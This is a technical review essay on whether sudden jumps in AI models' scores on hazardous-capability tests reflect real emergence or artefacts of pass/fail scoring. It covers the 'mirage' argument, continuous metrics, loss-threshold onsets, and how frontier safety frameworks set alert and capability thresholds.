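# Are Sudden Gains on Hazardous AI Tasks Real or an Effect of Measurement?

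## How test scores are made and what counts as a sudden gain

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the results to decide what safeguards each model needs. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers have improved models largely by adding more parameters, training text and computing power (compute).

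Sometimes one model fails every task on a test and a later model completes most of them. Researchers disagree about whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily without the test detecting it. For a company whose safety rules depend on test results, the answer affects how much warning it can expect before a model becomes dangerous.

### From one attempt to a verdict

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a cybersecurity test in which Gemini 3 Pro attempted hacking challenges at the skill level of an experienced security professional. Google used the test to estimate how much the model would reduce the cost of a serious attack. Each challenge is an item, and the set of items whose results go into one score is a suite.

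A test score starts with a model attempting an item. Language models usually pick their output partly by chance, so the same model can solve an item on one try and fail it on the next. Its success probability is the true chance that it solves the item on one attempt. A model with a success probability of 0.3 would solve the item about three times in ten. But a single attempt yields only a success or a failure, and either result is also quite likely from a model at 0.6, so the first loss of information happens before scoring.

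A person or program then marks the attempt. A pass/fail score gives full credit or none. Exact match is a pass/fail score for text, in which the whole output must equal the target. If the target is 5801, an answer of 5802 earns 0, the same as an unrelated word. Partial credit counts the steps completed within an item. Google's analysts split a cyber attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to acting on the objective. On an item with those seven phases, a model that completed four would earn 4/7 under partial credit and 0 under pass/fail.

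A continuous metric can change by arbitrarily small amounts. If a model raises the probability it gives to the correct option of a multiple-choice question from 0.2 to 0.3, but a wrong option still has a higher probability, the continuous metric shows the gain while the pass/fail mark stays at 0. Much of the research on sudden gains uses a continuous metric called per-token loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

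How much information a pass/fail mark discards depends on the cutoff. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, 53.86% of all runs pass when the cutoff is 75% of the available score. With the same runs, the pass rate falls to 31.72% at a cutoff of 85% and 7.38% at 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that when a tester imposes a cutoff on a score that changes smoothly as models grow, the pass rate can appear to jump suddenly. Pass/fail marks can also hide differences between the best models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports that benchmarks that could separate leading models on continuous results stopped separating them once the results were converted to pass/fail.

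Next, the testers combine the marks into a suite score. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older version of its suite, but 0 of the 13 in the newer version "end-to-end". The zero is hard to interpret because a test that is too hard gives models of different ability the same score of zero (or chance), which testers call a floor effect. For example, a model with a 0.01% chance of solving each item and a model with a 2% chance would usually both score 0 out of 13. Gemini 3 Pro may also have completed parts of some challenges, since the count only includes those solved "end-to-end".

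A related limit is resolution, the smallest difference in success probability that a test can detect. With 13 items and one attempt at each, the score can move only in steps of about 8 percentage points, and luck between attempts makes the real resolution coarser still. The formula for combining marks also affects resolution. The official score on the software benchmark SWE-fficiency is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that low values dominate. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* found that this score put all the models in a single tier, even though the marks it combined were continuous.

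The last step is to compare the score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards. Google defines its threshold for this test as enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". No particular number of solved challenges corresponds to that much help, so people have to judge what the score implies. To get some warning, Google also sets an alert line (its term is "alert threshold"), a score low enough that a model should cross it before reaching the capability threshold. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert line but had not reached the capability threshold. Two earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had already crossed the alert line, so this result gave little information about how much closer the new model had come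 to the capability threshold.

This final step combines a score with a good deal of expert judgement to reach something close to a yes or a no. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of AI developers, says that setting and evaluating such thresholds can be challenging. Some developers have instead tied a rule directly to a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose commitment to full dangerous-capability testing takes effect when a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Under this rule, a model that scores 51% would need full testing but one that scores 49% would not, even though the two may be equally capable.

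When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it records that as a third possible result and applies safeguards as though the model had reached it. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on that newer model's safety documents, the company's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of capability than the critical ones.

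### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

A gain can only be surprisingly sudden in comparison with steady improvement, and language models improve unusually steadily by one measure, average per-token loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured this loss while varying the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute. Loss fell as a power law in each, meaning that every doubling of one ingredient cuts the loss by about the same fraction, so long as the others do not run short. Some of these trends, which researchers call scaling laws, held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can use the curve for planning even though it remains unclear why loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges.

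A scaling law describes a model's average performance over a very broad body of text. Any one task makes up a tiny part of that text, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day. Its clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of language models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

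In early 2022 they warned, based on such cases, that a harmful ability might also be missing from every small model and then appear in a large one, where its developers would have had trouble anticipating it. They were arguing by analogy, since the three abrupt gains they plotted were in arithmetic, general-knowledge questions and short programs, and none was in a hazardous skill. The warning has nonetheless framed much of the later discussion.

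Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave sudden gains their usual name and definition. They call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. One is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was at fault and suggested a different design. Their inference was reasonable but wrong, since Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

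In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) call this the most widely used definition in the academic literature, though they prefer to look for a new mechanism inside the model rather than a sudden jump in scores. Dangerous-capability tests mostly record behaviour, so the older definition fits them better.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute two properties to emergent abilities, sharpness and unpredictability. An ability is sharp if it goes from absent to present almost at once as models grow, and unpredictable if nobody can foresee the model size at which this happens. A gain can have one property without the other. A score might rise sharply at the size a forecaster predicted, or start rising slowly at a size nobody expected. For someone preparing safeguards, the sharp gain that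 was forecast is probably easier to handle than the gradual one that wasn't.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played some part. On six tasks, they found that per-token loss on the correct answers was improving in small models even while their pass/fail and similar scores were near chance. They still thought all-or-nothing marking was "at best an incomplete explanation", because several of their examples were classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is itself all-or-nothing.

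### Three shapes and three axes

People who argue about "sudden" gains are often describing curves of different shapes. An onset is the point at which a flat curve begins to rise, whether the rise is fast or slow. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) documents onsets on two large multiple-choice tests, where accuracy and two continuous metrics all began to improve once a model's average loss had fallen below a certain level. This is evidence of a real turning point, but it doesn't show that models leap from failure to success there.

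A steep but continuous rise passes quickly through every value between low and high. A jump is a large change in ability over a small change in scale or training, with few or no values in between. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) comes closest to showing a jump. Repeated training runs of small models produced one cluster of good scores and another of bad ones, and both clusters remained when a continuous metric replaced exact match.

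A steep rise and a jump look identical on a plot with too few points. The GPT-3 addition result has long been used as an example of a jump, but it includes a score of 8% between the 1% and the 80%. The model that scored 80% was more than thirteen times the size of the one that scored 8%, and the reported figures include no models between those sizes. We therefore can't tell from the published scores whether models of intermediate size would have scored between 8% and 80%.

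The horizontal axis causes as much confusion as the shape of the curve. Wei and colleagues mostly plotted scores against training compute, which for most model families of the time rose with the number of parameters. Even so, the scale at which an ability emerged varied between models. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 at 175 billion and Google's LaMDA at 137 billion scored near chance. Better training data may have been part of the reason, though nobody had run the experiment that would isolate the cause.

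Scores can also be plotted against time within a single training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and testing those copies shows how the model learns. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) did this for tasks on which finished models improve suddenly as size increases, and found smooth growth during training. Ganguli and colleagues, however, point to "grokking", in which a single model learning a simple algorithmic task improves abruptly partway through training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, also cites several studies that found sharp transitions within single runs on continuous metrics. A curve can be smooth on one axis and abrupt on another, so evidence from one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

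The third axis, the sequence of released models, is the one that matters for the Google test. Successive releases can differ in size, data, training method and available tools all at once. Months may also pass between them, so a rise from 0 of 13 to, say, 9 of 13 would look the same to a tester whether the ability had jumped or had climbed steadily since the last release. Much of the research on emergent abilities concerns the other two axes, where experimenters can control what changes, but safety testers mostly have to compare releases.

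Schaeffer and colleagues argue that sudden gains come mainly from the choice of metric, and partly from having too few test items, while the underlying error rate falls smoothly. Other work, including *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argues that some gains stay abrupt however they are measured. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric", meaning whether the task gets done, and that a smoother measure may not predict it.

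## The case that sudden gains come from the scoring

The best-known argument that scoring produces sudden gains comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, whose 2023 paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) illustrates the idea with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher each week, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short stretch of training.

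If dangerous-capability scores behave this way, the models were improving before their scores rose, and testers could have detected the improvement earlier with a different measure.

### From smooth loss to a steep score

The derivation starts with a scaling law. Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, $N$, and suppose that per-token loss falls as a power law:

$$\text{loss}(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \quad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

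Undoing the logarithm in per-token loss gives the probability of the correct token:

$$p = \exp(-\text{loss}) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Now suppose the answer is $L$ tokens long and the marker uses exact match. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of full marks is

$$p^{L} = \exp\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

A grader could instead count the wrong tokens. An answer has $L(1-p)$ of them on average, and this number falls linearly as $p$ rises. The table gives both measures for answers of 1, 5 and 32 tokens.

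| Chance each token is right | Exact match, L = 1 | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 32 | Wrong tokens, L = 1 | Wrong tokens, L = 5 | Wrong tokens, L = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 3.4% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 19% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

On 32-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 16 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the slightly smaller improvement from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 53. The same improvements reduce the expected number of wrong tokens by 1.6 and 1.28, in proportion to their size. A tester who saw only the exact-match scores would think that ability had jumped dramatically between the second model and the third.

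The same formula can be applied in reverse to GPT-3's three-digit addition, where exact match rose from about 1% to 8% to 80% as the models grew. If each answer is treated as four digits, the fourth root of each score gives the chance of getting one digit right, which is about 32%, 53% and 95%. That looks like a steady climb, given that the last increase in model size was by far the largest. These figures are inferred, not measured, and they assume the digits are independent, but they show how gradual progress could produce a sudden jump in exact match.

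Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the answer is a single choice, so the argument based on $L$ doesn't apply. The score jumps from 0 to 1 when the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Schaeffer and colleagues propose replacing this score with a continuous metric, the Brier score, which for a question with two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct answer.

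### Too few items and too few models

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute sudden gains mainly to the choice of metric, but they name two other causes. One is having too few test items to detect a weak model's occasional successes. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a correct five-token answer about 3% of the time. It is more likely than not to score zero on a 20-item test, but on 1,000 items it would get about 31 right, enough to show that it has some ability.

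Small tests were common in the work that made emergence famous. Wei and colleagues examined 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models, and sorted most of them by whether their curves were emergent, smooth or flat. They left 40 unsorted, some because they had so few items that the results were too noisy. One task they classified as emergent, on logical arguments, had only 32 items. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* revisited four emergent BIG-Bench tasks but dropped one because its test set was too small.

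The remaining cause is testing too few large models, which leaves no data points on the steep part of the curve, as with GPT-3's addition scores.

Anyone forecasting how an ability will grow should therefore use a continuous metric or, if they insist on a pass/fail score, collect enough data to tell a small success probability from zero.

### Marking the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues derived predictions from this account and tested them on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, including the InstructGPT versions trained to follow instructions. They chose these models partly because GPT-3's arithmetic was a prominent example of emergence and partly because outsiders could query them. The models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

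Under exact match, accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. By this measure, performance improved gradually. This is a good design because both curves come from the same outputs, so a difference in what the models did can't explain why one curve is steeper.

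It is less clear that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but loses credit for only one token. Edit distance also penalizes surplus tokens, so a small model could improve its score by learning to stop after five digits, without getting any better at adding. Some of the smooth early progress may come from this. But a model that gets three digits out of four right is usually doing more than guessing, and the size of the numerical error isn't obviously a better guide to whether it has partly learned the method.

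The second test kept exact match and generated many more problems. With the extra data, every model in the family scored above chance, including the ones that had appeared unable to do the task. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. (Testers can get at small success probabilities in another way, by letting a model attempt the same problem many times.)

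Berti and colleagues object to how the paper presents this result. The plot has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more space than a rise from 0.1% to 1%, and they suggest that going from 10% to 100% is a significant jump. The curve is still steep on an ordinary axis, as Schaeffer and colleagues' own formula predicts. The extra data is therefore strong evidence against the claim that small models lacked the ability, but only weak evidence against the claim that accuracy rises sharply. Knowing that small models have some ability matters a good deal to safety testers, because even one success in a thousand attempts can warn them of a hazard they would miss if the measured rate were zero.

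### Counting the metrics in BIG-Bench

The GPT-3 tests covered only one model family and two tasks, so Schaeffer and colleagues used the published BIG-Bench results to check whether the pattern was general. They reasoned that a real change in a model should show up under any reasonable metric. If the scoring was responsible, emergence should appear mostly under a few harsh metrics.

They searched for it with a formula from the BIG-Bench project called the emergence score. Put the models in order of size and list their results $y_1, y_2, \dots$ on a task. Then

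$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\,\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median}\left((y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right)}}$$

The score divides the full range of results by the typical change from one model to the next. It is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. The score is low for a model family that improves in equal steps and high for one that stays flat and then improves suddenly.

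Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Because a high emergence score only suggests emergence, the researchers also checked the cases that Wei and colleagues had labelled by hand. These cases appeared under only 4 of the metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade.

The 92% is the paper's most quoted number, but the paper doesn't report what share of all BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. If most did, most emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues' partial answer is that BIG-Bench often applied several metrics to one task, so emergence could have appeared under the others.

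The emergence score has its own problems. Berti and colleagues consider the paper's threshold for emergence, a score above 100, much too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. The formula also ignores how far apart the models are in size. A jump between two models of nearly equal size counts the same as a jump across a twentyfold gap, though only the first would be good evidence of abruptness. Because the formula divides by a median, adding a few small models that all fail can raise the score enormously without any change in how the large ones perform.

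Some sudden gains will also appear by chance, because there are so many curves to look through. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is around a million).

Schaeffer and colleagues next used the published BIG-Bench outputs of Google's LaMDA models, also scoring the same answers in two ways. They took tasks they had classed as emergent under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues point out that this covered only three tasks, and that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric either. The result therefore rests on two tasks, which is weak support for a general claim about multiple-choice tests.

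Wei and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion after plotting three text-generation tasks under every metric that BIG-Bench provided, because the jumps remained under all of them. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for stretches of text that match a reference answer. But BLEU and ROUGE are also harsh metrics. BLEU multiplies the match scores for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that even a perfect copy of a three-word sentence scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, small rises in per-token error also made ROUGE drop sharply. These findings weaken the counterexamples but don't refute them, since the jumps also appeared under BLEURT, a metric this analysis doesn't cover.

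### Making a jump on purpose

The evidence so far consists of jumps that disappear when the scoring changes. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in small image models, choosing computer vision because they knew of no reports of abrupt gains there. In a 2024 interview about the work, Miranda compared this to an intervention in which researchers change one variable, the metric, and see whether emergence follows.

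One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. As the networks grew, the average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The researchers then invented a harsher measure, the share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, that share stayed flat and then rose steeply. A second experiment used transformers, the networks behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually, but when the network earned credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A third experiment did the same with handwritten digits and an older kind of image network.

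The resulting plots closely resemble published examples of emergence. They show that a metric can make a gain look sudden when there is no underlying leap, but not that this happened in any particular language task. Evidence for that has to come from the rescoring experiments, which cover few tasks.

### When tokens fail together

The formula $p^L$ assumes that errors are independent and that every token is equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true but defend the formula as an approximation that gives curves with roughly the right shape.

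How much this matters depends on how the errors cluster. If the tokens in an answer always succeed or fail together, the chance of getting all 32 right is the same as the chance of getting one right, so exact match rises no more sharply than per-token accuracy. Real models fall somewhere between this and full independence. The average number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$ in every case, because averages add up whether or not errors are linked.

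In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the independent-error formula, $p^L$, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They gave the models eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing a list, at many lengths, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted the results poorly. They got a much better fit, with some exceptions, by assuming that small errors in how the model attends to earlier tokens build up along the task, and that the answer goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. On this account, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then declines with length, but in the long run it declines more slowly than $p^L$ predicts. These results count against the details of the 2023 derivation but largely fit its central idea that a gradually changing quantity meets a cutoff.

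Tokens also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a small number of "key tokens" carry most of the risk and gives them their own error rate. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, the chance of a fully correct output becomes

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}$$

If the ordinary tokens almost never go wrong, the second factor is close to 1 and only $k$ matters. A 100-token answer with five hard decisions would then follow the five-token column of the table. Using the full length of the output instead would predict far too steep a curve.

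Other evidence points the other way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The models didn't need to plan or recall any facts. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on each step declined as the task went on. Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text, and this part persisted even when the researchers replaced the model's past answers with correct ones. The rest came from what they call self-conditioning, in which a model that sees its own earlier mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones.

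Self-conditioning affects partial credit but not exact-match scores. An exact-match score is lost at the first mistake, so later mistakes don't change it. But one mistake can lead to others, which raises the count of wrong steps. Partial credit can therefore be less smooth than $L(1-p)$ suggests, which is a problem for an argument that relies on it to reveal gradual progress.

### What the formula leaves open

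Even assuming independence, the formula explains less than it seems to. Researchers usually plot these curves against model size on a logarithmic axis, where a larger $L$ shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, because multiplying the loss by $L$ has the same effect as dividing every model's size by a constant. Performance on long answers looks emergent because this shift puts the flat part of the curve among the models that researchers have tested. How steeply the curve climbs depends on how quickly loss on that task falls as models grow.

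GPT-3's addition scores went from 8% to 80% as the model grew about thirteenfold. For that to happen, per-token loss on the sums had to fall by a factor of about eleven, whatever the length of the answer. Average loss on general text falls far more slowly than that. So scoring can explain why scores stay at zero for so long, and why they stay there longer when answers are longer. It doesn't explain why the model improved so quickly on those particular tokens. That improvement may well have been smooth, but a forecaster who had only the scaling law for average loss would not have known how fast it would be.

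The premise that loss on a task falls smoothly is also questionable. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues saw loss improve before scores did, but these results only partly support Schaeffer and colleagues. On the three tasks where models had to generate text, the loss curve also bent at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. On the three classification tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as models grew, until a certain scale where they separated and accuracy rose. A single unbroken power law wouldn't produce such bends.

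Multiple-choice tests raise a further difficulty for this explanation. Each question is marked right or wrong, but a suite averages hundreds or thousands of questions. If the correct option becomes the most probable at a different model size for each question, the average should rise gradually. A sharp rise means that many questions switched from wrong to right at around the same size. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models with a variant of the Brier score that considers only the probability given to the right option. Scores on a set of Persian questions, which had looked emergent under ordinary marking, improved smoothly, but scores on the large general-knowledge test MMLU and a set of arithmetic questions still rose sharply.

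Wu and Lo suggest that averaging easy and hard questions together can make gains look sudden. They sorted each test's questions by difficulty and found that, among the smaller models, performance on hard questions got worse with size while performance on easy ones improved. Later, performance on the easy questions dipped too. The opposing trends roughly cancelled, so the total stayed flat until both groups began to improve together. A continuous metric does not correct this, so a tester would have to look at easy and hard questions separately to see any change.

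The arithmetic experiments also used few models. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four sizes for outside use: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, so a straight line between those two points is a guess under either edit distance or exact match. Testing too few models is one of the causes of apparent jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves warn about. Berti and colleagues add that some of the edit-distance curves are visibly irregular, and that the paper gives no error bounds or statistical test for its claim that the data match the formula "qualitatively". Results from four models can show that a jump under exact match needn't be a jump under another measure, but they can't rule out a break between the two largest sizes.

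### A narrower claim than the headlines

Schaeffer and colleagues were careful about most of this. They write in their limitations section that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". They accept that a rival theory, in which the scaling law itself has breaks, could be true of some abilities while theirs is true of others. They also allow that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and that human judgement might itself have thresholds.

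Public accounts went further. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said readers needn't worry about creating artificial general intelligence by accident. It quotes Schaeffer as saying that if such a system emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support so broad a reassurance. They cover arithmetic, some multiple-choice questions and small image models, and in each case the researchers already knew which task to look at and had a smoother way to score it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others.

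The results also come from the period of GPT-3 and LaMDA, when models answered the sums directly and the length of the answer was a reasonable measure of the length of the task. Newer models often write pages of reasoning before they answer, and may notice and fix mistakes as they go, so we can no longer judge from the number of digits in the answer how many steps the model had to get right. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning first, could not complete even four steps of their running-total task in a single turn, while R1, the version that reasons first, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

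The compounding argument still applies to long tasks of this kind if every step has to succeed and the model can't recover from errors. With a success rate of 0.90 per step, a model has about an even chance of finishing a task of six or seven steps. At 0.99 that length rises to about 69 steps, and at 0.999 to about 693. Sinha and colleagues use this relationship to argue that small and shrinking gains on short tests can accompany very large gains in the length of task a model can finish. On a suite made up entirely of 100-step tasks, a model at 0.90 would score almost zero, while one at 0.999 would pass about nine times in ten.

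## The case that some sudden gains are real

If harsh scoring produces sudden gains, they should disappear when researchers score the same models with a continuous metric. In several experiments they remained, which is the best evidence that some sudden gains are real.

Some reported transitions fail this test. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. They found a transition in the words it produced, including how many were correct, but no sign of it in the model's loss. A word is correct only if every character is right, so the scoring explanation predicts roughly this pattern.

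In other experiments, the continuous metric also changed abruptly. Some show a jump, but the largest experiment shows only an onset.

### A turning point in training loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a team from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 language models from scratch. The models had the same training text, architecture and method of splitting text into tokens, but differed in number of parameters and amount of training. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. The team trained each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens.

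Researchers plotted test scores against each model's average training loss instead of its size. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly, and when it did, the two scored about the same. Loss was therefore a better guide to ability than size or compute.

On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2. Those four tests were MMLU, which covers general knowledge; C-Eval, a similar set of Chinese exam questions; GSM8K, a set of maths word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. MMLU questions have four options, so the models scored about 25% by guessing until they reached that loss. After that, their scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

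The onset on MMLU can't be explained by a shortage of questions. The test has 14,042, so luck would typically move a guessing model's score by only about 0.4 percentage points, and a model two points above chance would have stood out. There were also no large gaps between the models, since the team had about 200 saved copies to test. The only explanation left from Schaeffer and colleagues is the choice of metric.

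To check it, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which also began to improve only once loss had fallen below a threshold. The other was the Brier score, in a version that adds up the squared errors on all the options:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\left(y_{ij}-p_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$ on question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

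The Brier score is the hardest metric to reconcile with the team's argument, because it was already improving before the onset. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, which averages 1.5 if the right answers are spread evenly across four options. A model that always gives each option 25% is also guessing, but it scores 0.75, which is half the error. The models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold, so the earlier improvement probably came from learning to spread their confidence across the options.

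The same problem may affect the evidence that sudden gains are an effect of measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the sudden gains disappeared. The Zhipu and Tsinghua team calculates that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks. If so, much of the smooth improvement may come from models getting better at hedging between answer choices. The calculation depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their scores, so it weakens their evidence but doesn't refute it.

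The team proposes to define emergence by loss, so that an emergent ability is one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. If $L$ is a model's loss and $\eta$ is the loss at the turning point, then

$$\text{performance above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as loss falls. Nothing in the formula requires $f$ to begin with a leap. The team combines it with a scaling law for models trained on the same amount of text:

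$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. The ability then appears once

$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A smooth scaling law and a fixed turning point in loss therefore produce an ability that is missing from every model below a certain size, which is the pattern Wei and colleagues described. That size is hard to predict because loss falls slowly as models grow. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a 5% error in the gap between $\eta$ and $L_\infty$ would make the predicted size wrong by about 60%. The team also found $\eta$ by watching models cross it, which can't be done for an ability that no model has yet.

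The team applied continuous metrics to only two of the four tests, MMLU and C-Eval. It scored GSM8K and the translation by exact match, so the scoring explanation could still account for those two onsets. Across the saved copies, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.975 on GSM8K but only −0.804 on MMLU (−1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score). If the GSM8K scores before the onset had been pure noise, the correlation should probably have been closer to MMLU's. This hints that the scores may have been rising gradually, at values too small to notice on a plot.

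The evidence for the onset also comes from only three models. The team trained 28 smaller ones on up to 500 billion tokens each, but none clearly scored above chance on the four tests. Results from two open model families were also inconclusive, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers didn't release copies from partway through training. Other developers can't apply the figure of 2.2 to their own models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

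Defenders of the scoring explanation could also cite Wu and Lo's finding about easy and hard questions. If opposite trends cancelled out here too, the models were changing before the onset in ways that neither accuracy nor the continuous metrics showed.

### Training runs that split into two groups

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, which hides the effect of luck. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and usually the order of its training examples. Researchers can see how much of a result was luck by training several models that differ only in their seed.

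*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a paper by Harvard researchers, did this with small transformers on two toy tasks. The researchers trained 250 models of each size to count upwards from one number to another, and 200 models of each size to add long numbers. They then tested the models on problems longer than the training examples, which a model that has learned a general method should be able to solve. Models trained to count sequences of up to 30 numbers had to produce 60, and models trained on addition up to length 35 had to manage 40.

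At many sizes, the results were bimodal. One group of runs handled the longer problems well and another mostly failed, with few in between.

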